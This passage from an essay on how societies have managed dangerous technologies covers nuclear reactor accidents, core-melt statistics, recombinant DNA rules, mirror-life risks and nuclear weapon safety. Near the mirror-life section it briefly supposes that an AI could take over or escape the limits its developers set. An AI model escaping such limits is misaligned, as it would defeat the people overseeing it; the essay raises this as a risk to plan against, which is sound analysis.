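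The containment building trapped most of the radioactive material that escaped from the fuel. The accident exposed people living within fifty miles to, on average, less than 1 per cent of the radiation they got each year from natural sources. The reactor's design had limited the harm from a long series of errors, as intended. But prevention had failed, and regulators had been so confident in it that they no longer considered core melts when licensing reactors. They had concentrated on dramatic failures, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and assumed that a reactor able to survive those would also survive a stuck valve.

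Much of the same sequence had already happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open there too, and the operators cut back the emergency water. They found the problem after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so little harm resulted. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged his employer to warn its customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. Airlines had similarly failed to share news of a near miss before the TWA crash of 1974.

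American power companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. About once every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. It grades each plant confidentially and tells chief executives how theirs compare. It also collects reports of minor faults and circulates the lessons. Companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant might turn the public against all of them. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s.

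Peer inspection could still miss a serious fault. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had corroded through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the cooling water. The federal regulator had considered ordering the plant to shut for inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run for several more weeks.

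### Chernobyl's known flaw

The Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine used RBMK reactors, which had two flaws that made each other more dangerous. When cooling water turns to steam, the chain reaction weakens in most power reactors, but in an RBMK it could strengthen, making more steam and strengthening the reaction further. Operators slowed the reaction by lowering rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that split the atoms, but most rods also had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the lower core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there grew stronger, and an emergency shutdown could begin by increasing the power.

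On 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl's Unit 4 tested whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. They ran the test at well below the planned power, with nearly all the control rods raised. The power surged and destroyed the reactor, which had no containment building able to withstand such an accident. In a 1992 report re-examining the accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that nobody knew for certain what had started the surge, but that the descending rods had probably been a decisive factor.

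The IAEA's report and the Soviet inquiry published with it list several earlier warnings.

| Year | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | An accident damaged the RBMK at Leningrad Unit 1 | Plants had to keep a minimum number of rods in the core, but Chernobyl's staff did not learn what had caused the accident |
| 1982 | Fuel failed at Chernobyl Unit 1 | Very limited changes, at most |
| 1983 | Tests at Ignalina, in Lithuania, showed that lowering the rods could at first strengthen the reaction | The chief design engineer told other RBMK plants and promised to change the design, but did not; the plants did not adopt the limits he recommended |
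| 1984 | Expert commissions proposed bringing existing RBMKs partly up to Soviet safety standards | The proposals ignored some of the characteristics that mattered in 1986 |

Staff at Chernobyl and other plants drew the wrong lesson even from the response to the Leningrad accident. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they thought the minimum number of rods was there to help them spread power evenly through the core, and did not realise that it also kept the reactor from becoming unstable. According to a letter about the Ignalina tests, translated on the website Forgotten Chernobyl, engineers had previously seen a slightly weaker version of the rod effect at Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4. Many people who knew about the effect apparently thought the conditions that made it dangerous would never occur.

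The underlying danger was known even earlier, from a 1955 accident in which a small experimental reactor in Idaho partly melted. That accident led to a design rule that rising power should itself weaken the chain reaction, as Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) recount in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. At the time of the Chernobyl accident, Unit 4 was in a state where rising power strengthened the chain reaction.

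Soviet officials at first blamed the operators almost entirely, and the IAEA found their account plausible in 1986. In a later report, the IAEA withdrew some of the accusations because several supposed violations had not broken any rule, though it still judged the operators' conduct harshly. Meanwhile, Soviet engineers had modified the remaining RBMKs. They added neutron-absorbing material, redesigned the rods and installed a shutdown system that could act within 2.5 seconds, whereas the old rods had taken 18 seconds to descend fully. The engineers evidently could correct the flaws once they had to, but before the accident the Soviet Union had no independent regulator strong enough to make them.

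About 35 people died from injuries or acute radiation soon after the explosion, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a projection of about 4,000 later cancer deaths. Other projections are several times higher. In 1989 nuclear operators around the world founded an association modelled partly on INPO, so that operators in different countries would inspect one another's plants and share what they learned.

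### Fukushima and the limits of redundancy

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The emergency generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant and left most of it without power for cooling. Three reactors melted down. The plant had plenty of spare generators, but much of its backup electrical equipment stood where one flood could reach it.

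There were warnings before the Fukushima accident too. In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment, and the French then strengthened their flood defences. In 2008 engineers working for Fukushima's owner calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres. The company asked for further study and did not raise its defences in time. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reviewed what the industry had changed after each major accident and found that learning had been patchy, especially across national borders.

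Estimates of the harm from the Fukushima accident vary. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts deaths from the evacuation at roughly fifty and expected deaths from radiation at about zero. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, count at least 573 deaths from the evacuation, expect hundreds of future cancer deaths, and put the cost at $166 billion. Since the accident, many countries have required plants to keep pumps and power supplies that should survive a similar disaster, and reactors with newer designs can cool themselves for longer without outside electricity.

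### How often cores have melted

In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, an official American report, estimated that there would be one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. It based this on which combinations of faults could cause a melt and how likely each combination was. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, instead divided the number of actual core melts by reactors' total operating time. They counted four in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, or about one per 3,700.

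Rose and Sweeting's later chapter, *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, explains that they included only commercial power reactors, not military or experimental ones. The four accidents were Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and a little-known one near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967. They counted Fukushima's three melted reactors as one accident because the meltdowns had the same cause. They did not count two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, in which small amounts of fuel melted, although the Scottish accident was also limited to a small part of the core. With only four accidents, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between one per 1,442 reactor-years and one per 13,548.

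The total has since passed 20,000 reactor-years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, without another core melt. The association, which represents the industry, counts only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents. The IAEA listed 417 operating reactors in July 2026. The table uses these totals to show how much the result depends on which accidents are counted.

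| What counts as an accident | Number | Reactor-years per accident | Expected years between accidents, with 417 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl and Fukushima only | 2 | 10,000 | 24 |
| Rose and Sweeting's four core melts | 4 | 5,000 | 12 |
| The same four and the two at Saint-Laurent | 6 | 3,300 | 8 |
| All six, with each melted Fukushima reactor counted separately | 8 | 2,500 | 6 |
| *Prediction of 1975* | – | 20,000 | 48 |

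Under every rule, accidents have been at least twice as frequent as the prediction. If the prediction had been right for all the world's reactors, there would have been less than a 1 per cent chance of four or more core melts by the end of 2011. However, the 1975 study analysed typical American reactors, which were very unlike the RBMK. American reactors had one core melt in about 3,700 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one in that time was 17 per cent, so the American record is too short to refute the prediction for American reactors. Some later calculations gave much higher rates. The highest that Rose and Sweeting cite, about one core melt per 2,900 reactor-years, is slightly higher than the rate they observed.

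Specialists who make such calculations reply that many of the estimates cover only faults that begin inside the plant during normal operation, as Wheatley and colleagues note in their 2015 paper. On that view, the method is sound, but people have mistaken the results for the total risk. An estimate that leaves out floods could be correct about the risk of pipe and valve failures and still omit most of the danger of living beside the Fukushima plant.

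### Whether the industry has learned

Four core melts are too few to show a trend, so both groups of researchers also looked at smaller accidents. They had to rely on unofficial lists because the IAEA keeps its incident reports public for only twelve months.

Rose and Sweeting's estimate of learning depends on which list of accidents they use. The 16 relevant accidents on a list from the *Guardian* newspaper show no statistically significant learning. A list of 99 by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool suggests that a reactor's yearly chance of an accident fell from 1 per cent in 1963 to 0.4 per cent in 2010. Operating experience grew about 150-fold over the same period, so the learning was slow. Better accident reporting could hide some of the improvement. More than half the accidents on Sovacool's list happened in the United States, and Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American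 reactors had accidents more often or Americans recorded a larger share of them.

Sovacool also worked with Wheatley and Sornette on a larger list of 216 events from 1952 to 2014, which includes accidents at fuel factories and waste sites as well as reactors. They measured severity in money, including a monetary value for deaths, and focused on the 104 events that cost at least $20 million. The rate of these events fell substantially after the 1960s, dropped markedly after Chernobyl, and then levelled off at about 0.003 per reactor per year. Wheatley and colleagues regard this as firm evidence that the industry learned from accidents.

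They found no such improvement in the worst accidents. In the smaller dataset of their 2015 paper, the median cost of events above the $20 million threshold fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the most expensive events became more extreme. Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84 per cent of the damage in the larger dataset. Assuming 388 operating reactors, the 2016 paper estimates a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

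The paper suggests that the reforms after Three Mile Island may have helped replace frequent, cheaper accidents with rare, very expensive ones. This is possible, but two such expensive accidents are weak evidence for it. Neither happened in the United States, where the reforms were strongest, and the RBMK's flaws were unrelated to them. A safer conclusion is that plant operators learned most about frequent faults, which did not protect the plants against rare combinations of faults.

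The World Nuclear Association says that the risk of accidents is low and declining. The record since Fukushima is too short to show whether it is declining. Even if the rate had stayed at one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, there would have been about a one-in-four chance of no core melts in the roughly 5,200 reactor-years since 2011.

### Built-in precaution or normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after Three Mile Island and published it in a book of that name in 1984. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that operators cannot fully foresee or understand, and in which a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Safety devices may prevent some accidents, but they also make the system more complicated. Perrow meant that better management could never eliminate such accidents, not that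 they would be frequent.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the law professor Edward Parson, instead counts nuclear power as a success, for much the same reasons as aviation. Engineers built precaution into the equipment, the training and the organisations, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. Parson compares nuclear power with coal, whose pollution killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010. By his figures, replacing American coal plants with Soviet-style reactors would have saved lives even if three reactors had exploded like Chernobyl every year.

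Rose and Sweeting think their accident rate supports Perrow. It fits his claim that major accidents will continue, but the rate would be the same if operators had neglected dangers they could have dealt with. Three Mile Island is his best case, because several small faults and a misleading instrument combined to confuse trained people. Even there, a clear warning about the earlier incident at Davis-Besse might have prevented the accident. Chernobyl and Fukushima fit less well, because engineers had identified the faulty control rods at Chernobyl and the possible height of a tsunami at Fukushima years earlier.

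Parson and Perrow can both be right, because Parson judges reactors mainly by how many people they have killed, and Perrow by whether anyone can rule out a catastrophe. Parson warns that a few decades of low death tolls may be too short a record to judge a hazard whose worst accidents are rare. The comparison with coal also works only because even Chernobyl did limited harm by national standards. An AI developer could use several layers of protection, as reactors do, but would need reason to believe that no single cause could defeat them all, and that people could recover if one did.

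Perrow thought the right response depended on how much harm an accident could do and how easily people could manage without the technology. He wanted to keep and improve aviation, restrict genetic engineering, and abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

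## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: precautions before any accident

When Perrow recommended restricting genetic engineering in 1984, American biologists had already restricted it and then lifted most of the restrictions. In 1974, before anybody was hurt, they paused some experiments. They then allowed most work only under conditions in which a mistake should do little harm, and relaxed the rules as tests gave reassuring results. Since 2024 many biologists have argued that even this method would be too dangerous for mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism, because the first mistake might be impossible to undo.

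### The pause of 1974 and the rules of 1976

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into a bacterium common in the human gut. He cancelled the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria infected a laboratory worker and turned out to cause tumours in people. In 1973 scientists at a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to appoint a committee on the risks, and Berg became its chairman.

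The committee published its advice as a letter in *Science* and *Nature* in July 1974. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Scientists complied, although no law required them to. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique and so were asking for limits on their own work.

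In February 1975, scientists from many countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to continue the pause on the most dangerous experiments and to allow the rest under safety rules. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human", though people often remember it as a model of scientific self-government. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and Campos says the participants began drafting guidelines only after lawyers raised the question of liability.

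The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar rules into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required two kinds of containment, with stricter rules for more hazardous experiments. Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory. For the most hazardous permitted work, it meant air locks, equipment to decontaminate the air, and shower rooms. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive if they got out, usually *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium.

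The guidelines also banned six classes of experiment, though the NIH could make exceptions. Scientists could not grow more than ten litres of altered organisms or deliberately release any into the environment. They could not use DNA from certain disease-causing organisms or genes for toxins that harm vertebrates. They also could not create certain plant diseases or transfer drug resistance to organisms that cause disease.

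Morone and Woodhouse point out that this made the regulators' task much easier than it was with large reactors. The NIH could concentrate on the worst an escaped organism might do, rather than having to foresee every way an organism might escape.

### Deliberate worst-case tests

The public became alarmed just as the scientists were reaching agreement. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, fought a planned Harvard laboratory and warned of an incurable disease or "even a monster". In 1977 members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, including one to create a national commission similar to the nuclear regulator. None reached the floor of either chamber, partly because researchers had begun to produce evidence on whether altered bacteria could survive outside a laboratory, spread and cause disease.

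In at least four sets of studies, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, all of which died within a few days. Researchers also tested the stools of 64 people who worked with K-12 over two years and never found it. These results were reassuring about healthy people, but the experts who reviewed them warned that antibiotics, starvation or an unusual diet might help the bacteria settle in the gut. The NIH issued laboratory rules to deal with some of these dangers, though Morone and Woodhouse doubted that anyone could enforce them.

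The NIH also paid for a "worst-case" experiment, in which scientists deliberately tried to make a dangerous organism. They put the DNA of a virus into E. coli K-12 and gave the altered bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations made mice ill, and it did so far less often than the virus itself would have. Most scientists concluded that putting the DNA inside the bacteria made it safer to handle. Critics replied that this one combination had infected mice by a route that did not exist before the experiment. In related tests on hamsters, tumours appeared only when the bacteria carried two copies of the virus, but bacteria could end up with two copies by accident.

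Other researchers estimated the harm that bacteria engineered to make insulin could do if they escaped. They assumed that the bacteria had replaced all the normal *E. coli* in a person's gut and were producing as much insulin as they could. Even then, the researchers expected little or no effect on the person.

The NIH relaxed its rules in stages. In 1978 it reduced the biological containment required for work with K-12 to the lowest level. In 1981 it exempted most K-12 experiments from the guidelines, and by spring 1982 it no longer banned any class of experiment outright. It considered abolishing the guidelines that year but kept them. Releasing altered organisms outdoors remained contentious, and in 1984 a federal judge delayed a field test of bacteria designed to protect crops from frost.

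Trial and error therefore began only after biologists had taken steps to make errors survivable. The tests were also unusually informative because biologists had examined the same weakened strain that most laboratories later used, which avoided much of the distribution shift that had misled the Comet's engineers. Morone and Woodhouse regard recombinant DNA as the clearest example of the five strategies they found in American regulation.

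### Whether the danger was ever large

The precautions may have contributed little to the good outcome. By the late 1980s scientists had done thousands of experiments without any known harm to health, but the result would have been the same if the organisms had been harmless from the start. Later research suggested that most were. In most experiments the inserted DNA made up no more than 1 per cent of the bacterium's genes, and plant or animal DNA did not work in a bacterium unless somebody deliberately altered the DNA.

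When containment is good, a clean record is only weak evidence that the organisms are harmless. Suppose someone in 1976 thought the organisms were equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that containment had a 95 per cent chance of preventing an outbreak if they were dangerous. After several years without an outbreak, that person should raise the probability that the organisms were harmless from 50 to only 51 per cent. The feeding studies and the worst-case experiment were much better evidence, because dangerous organisms would probably have produced worse results. The record since the early 1980s is also more informative, because by then scientists were doing similar experiments with few special precautions.

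Some critics suspected that scientists agreed the risk was low because they wanted to avoid outside control. The NIH was both funding the research and regulating it, and some biologists were taking well-paid jobs in a new industry. Self-interest probably had some influence, but the Atomic Energy Commission had the same two roles, and experts on nuclear power kept disagreeing. A more important reason for the agreement was that biologists could test their claims by experiment, whereas estimates of reactor safety concerned events that had mostly never happened.

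The precautions were reasonable given what biologists knew at the time. A few were sure there was no danger, but most favoured caution "until we find out", in Morone and Woodhouse's paraphrase. The delay also did fairly little harm. American regulators approved insulin made by altered bacteria in 1982, eight years after the pause began. The case is weak evidence that people can control a very dangerous technology, because recombinant DNA may not have been very dangerous. It is better evidence that scientists can find out whether a technology is dangerous without risking a disaster, provided they can limit the harm first.

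### How mirror bacteria might spread

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. In all known life, DNA and RNA consist of right-handed units and proteins of left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism would have the opposite forms throughout. Scientists would have to build one, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all these molecules in existing life at once.

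Until recently, many scientists wanted to make mirror bacteria. In February 2019, about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the biologist John Glass told Ornes. Such bacteria might manufacture long-lasting drugs or help to explain the origin of life. Glass recalled that nobody at the meeting specialised in immunology or infectious disease.

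Some enthusiasts had considered mirror life safe because it would hardly interact with ordinary life. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could serve as a self-contained system for experiments. People had made a similar mistake with CFCs, because the stability that made them safe to use in kitchens also made them dangerous in the stratosphere.

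The biologist Kevin Esvelt of MIT began studying the risks after 2019. In 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, an infectious-disease specialist at Stanford, hoping he would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he asked could find one. Several scientists who had hoped to build mirror cells joined the inquiry and changed their minds. In December 2024 they were among the 38 people, including Church, who published a warning in *Science*.

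Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that cells that normally detect invaders might miss a mirror bacterium. Many immune defences work by fitting one molecule to another, and a molecule of the wrong handedness fits badly, as a left hand does in a right glove. Later defences would also be weaker. Immune cells usually cut an invader's proteins into pieces and display them, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably lead to antibodies.

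Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and a healthy immune system removes them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply until they killed the host. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria, explains that they would not need toxins or special adaptations, because an undefended body would be warm and full of food. Animals and plants depend on similar defences, so one type of mirror bacterium might infect a very wide range of species.

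Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them, and most antibiotics made by competing microbes might not work on them. They would have more trouble finding food, because many nutrients are also left- or right-handed. But *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and a mirror version could do the same. Adamala and colleagues concede that their analysis is uncertain, but they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

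### Why containment might not be enough

The precautions that worked for recombinant DNA would be much less useful for mirror life. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, but it might evolve to do without the nutrient, or somebody might make a mistake. Working in a high-security laboratory would not remove the risk either, because accidents happen there too.

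A bigger problem is that other people could undo the safeguards. Two of the *Science* authors, writing for Think Global Health, distinguish between making mirror bacteria "safe" and making them "secure". They think that once any mirror bacterium existed, someone with moderate training in molecular biology could remove its built-in limits. Biologists studied recombinant DNA safely by starting with a weakened organism, but making a weakened mirror organism would be most of the work of making a dangerous one.

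Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but Adamala and colleagues do not think anyone could deploy them across whole ecosystems. They therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They would also forbid making a full mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, which are both important steps toward a mirror organism. They support continued work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as drugs.

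Researchers can safely test how immune cells respond to a mirror protein, but the response to a whole living mirror bacterium might be different, and the only direct test would be to make one. If everyone follows the recommendation against making one, researchers may never learn for certain whether it was necessary.

### The critics' case

Zhu (2025) argues in *Nature* that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a moratorium on basic research would be premature. Ting Zhu's laboratory at Westlake University in China took nearly four years to synthesise a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, and expects to need several more years. Nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its separate parts.

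Zhu also questions the prediction about immunity. A bacterium contains complex sugars called glycans, which are less uniformly left- or right-handed than proteins or DNA. The immune system might therefore react more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than to an isolated mirror protein. This is a good reason to do more experiments on mirror glycans, but a weaker reason to be confident in the body's defenses, which would have to kill the bacteria as well as detect them.

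Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, is less worried still. He told Ornes that, among possible harms to humanity, mirror life was "about position 382 on my list". But he also thought too much was unknown for anyone to assess the risk well, which makes his low ranking hard to justify.

Zhu compares an early moratorium to banning molecular cloning, another name for copying recombinant DNA, long before it had produced insulin. Biologists did pause some of that work in 1974, and insulin still followed, so the comparison supports narrow restrictions more than no restrictions. But within two years they had replaced most of the pause with containment rules that let them test the altered organisms. Nobody could test a mirror organism without first lifting the ban on making one.

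Zhu proposes updating the rules as knowledge improves instead of imposing a moratorium. The first ordinary self-replicating cell assembled from biological parts would serve as a checkpoint. Because a mirror cell would be much harder to build, governments would still have time to act after that. This depends on how long it would take to get from the ordinary cell to a mirror cell. The United States took sixteen years to turn the Franklin Institute's findings into an effective steamboat law, and governments took thirteen years to go from the first prediction of ozone depletion to the Montreal Protocol. The checkpoint would have to give a similar amount of warning, or governments would have to act much faster.

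In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) find few reliable early warning signs and warn that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. Zhu is probably right that there is time to study mirror molecules before deciding on every restriction. But the case for waiting to ban mirror organisms themselves is weak, since hardly any of the benefits Zhu describes would require creating one.

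### What scientists and governments have done

In February 2025 scientists returned to Asilomar to discuss mirror life. Nearly a hundred researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create it unless future research convincingly showed that the risks would not be severe. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO, the United Nations science and culture agency, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other private funders have said they will not pay for research leading to them. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

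The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, prohibits federal funding for work that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote includes creating mirror organisms in that category. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban designing organisms purely on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution that the government considers a concern. Stopping privately funded work would require a new law. As of September 2026, no government had banned mirror-life research by law, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report.

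### What made restraint possible

Biologists had several advantages in both cases.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976 | Mirror life, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A small group of laboratories, many with public funding | Nobody yet |
| Profit given up at once | Little, because the technique had no practical application yet | Little, because chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror organisms |
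| Where the line fell | Six banned classes of experiment, and containment for the rest | No mirror organisms, with disagreement about the steps before them |
| Safe tests | Weakened versions of the real organisms | Individual molecules only |

The first advantage may last for some time with mirror life. *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, in The Scientist, reports researchers' estimate that making mirror microbes would take ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars. In 2025 the two writers in Think Global Health knew of nobody who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. But restraint has to be nearly universal, because one laboratory could release an organism that spread everywhere. Kalra and colleagues note that the materials and skills are available around the world. They want the United States to work with China on shared limits and to promise not to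 develop mirror life even if it suspects others are doing so.

Commercial pressure can also grow quickly. Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, before most of the reassuring tests. Glass told Noema, in *The Doomsday Organism*, that he can imagine a drug company promising to keep its mirror organisms safely contained. At a recent meeting of the Biophysical Society of Japan, a speaker presented estimates of the economic value of products that mirror life might make possible, according to *Mirror life at the crossroads*.

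It is clear that research should stop short of creating a living mirror organism, but scientists disagree about which earlier steps to allow. Kate Adamala, first author of the *Science* warning, would stop before mirror ribosomes, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build those ribosomes because they could speed up drug discovery. Banning only the finished organism would sacrifice few medical benefits, while banning earlier steps would be safer but sacrifice more of them.

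AI companies have fewer of these advantages. Only a few can train the most capable models, but they already earn large sums from them, so they would lose much more from a pause than biologists did in 1974. They also have no obvious point at which to stop, because the chance that an AI could take over may rise gradually from one model to the next. They could still follow the order that biologists used with recombinant DNA, by limiting the harm a new model could do if it failed, testing that same model, and only then giving it more freedom. This would fail, as it might for mirror life, if the model could escape its limits or somebody else could easily remove them.

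## Nuclear weapons: a disaster that cannot be rehearsed

Gates counted nuclear weapons among the dangers that people had learned to manage, but the weapons pose two hazards. One is an accident, in which a bomb falls, burns or goes off by mistake. Armed forces have had dozens of such accidents without a nuclear explosion, and engineers built safer bombs because of them. The other is a large nuclear war, which has never happened and, like a mirror-life disaster, could be fully tested only by letting it happen.

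### Accidents with the bombs

A typical nuclear bomb has a core of plutonium or uranium surrounded by ordinary explosive. To cause a nuclear explosion, the ordinary explosive has to go off evenly all around the core. In a crash or fire, it is more likely to go off at one point, which scatters radioactive metal but usually doesn't cause a nuclear explosion.

The US Defense Department has listed 32 serious accidents with its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One went through most of the steps that normally lead to an explosion. Parker Jones, a government safety engineer, wrote in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

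On 17 January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling over Palomares, a village in southern Spain. Seven airmen died and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and spread plutonium over farmland. American troops shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants to the United States, and the navy took about eighty days to recover the bomb that had landed in the sea. Two years later a B-52 caught fire and crashed on sea ice near the American air base at Thule, Greenland, killing one of the crew. The conventional explosives in all four of its bombs went off, again without a nuclear explosion.

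After the Thule accident the air force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air. In 1968 the Defense Department also set a standard that a new weapon should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in a crash or fire. Engineers met it partly by adding a switch that closes only when it receives a particular coded signal, and a component that fails early in a fire and disables the bomb. They also introduced an explosive that seldom goes off when dropped or burned.

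The fixes spread slowly, even though these accidents were visible and survivable, investigators could find the causes, and one government owned all the bombs. In 1990 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported to Congress that only about a quarter of American weapons had the safer explosive.

An accident could also have started a war. The Thule bomber's mission included monitoring a radar station that would warn of a Soviet attack. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that a nuclear explosion at the station could have looked like the start of such an attack.

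### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Before testing the first bomb, American scientists had to rule out the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller pointed out that an atomic explosion would produce heat without precedent on Earth. He asked whether that heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, travelled to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind (quoted in Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

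The physicist Hans Bethe soon estimated that a runaway reaction was very unlikely, and further calculations convinced Teller. A few hours before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves.

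Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller did not set out the full argument until 1946, a year after the test, in the secret report LA-602. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains the physics, and the forum post *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* works through the numbers.

1. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller first estimated how fast fusion would heat the air. Where they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption. They supposed that nearly every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause fusion, and that each fusion would release as much energy as the most productive likely reaction.
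2. They then estimated how fast the air would lose energy. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes.
3. They compared the two rates, calling the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. At lower temperatures the losses were thousands of times larger. At the most dangerous temperature, many billions of degrees, they were still 1.6 times as large. A further way of losing energy to light would have widened that margin.
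4. Finally, they asked how much air a bomb would have to heat. The particles that would spread the reaction travel about 57 metres through air, so a smaller ball of hot air would lose them before they could keep it burning. The Trinity bomb had only about one hundred-millionth of the energy needed to heat a ball that size.

The argument therefore had a second margin, much larger than the thin safety factor. Even if the safety factor had been wrong, the bomb could not have reached the conditions in which the error mattered. In a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, LA-602 warned that much larger bombs might come closer to those conditions, but said that the extra energy losses would probably prevent a chain reaction even then.

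The weak point was that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. LA-602 recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure this, without telling the experimenters why anyone wanted the data. They found that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. Scientists could test the most uncertain part of the argument safely, as atmospheric chemists later did with CFCs, but they did so years after Trinity. The measurements became more important as bombs grew 2,500-fold, from Trinity's 20 kilotons to the 50 megatons of a Soviet test in 1961.

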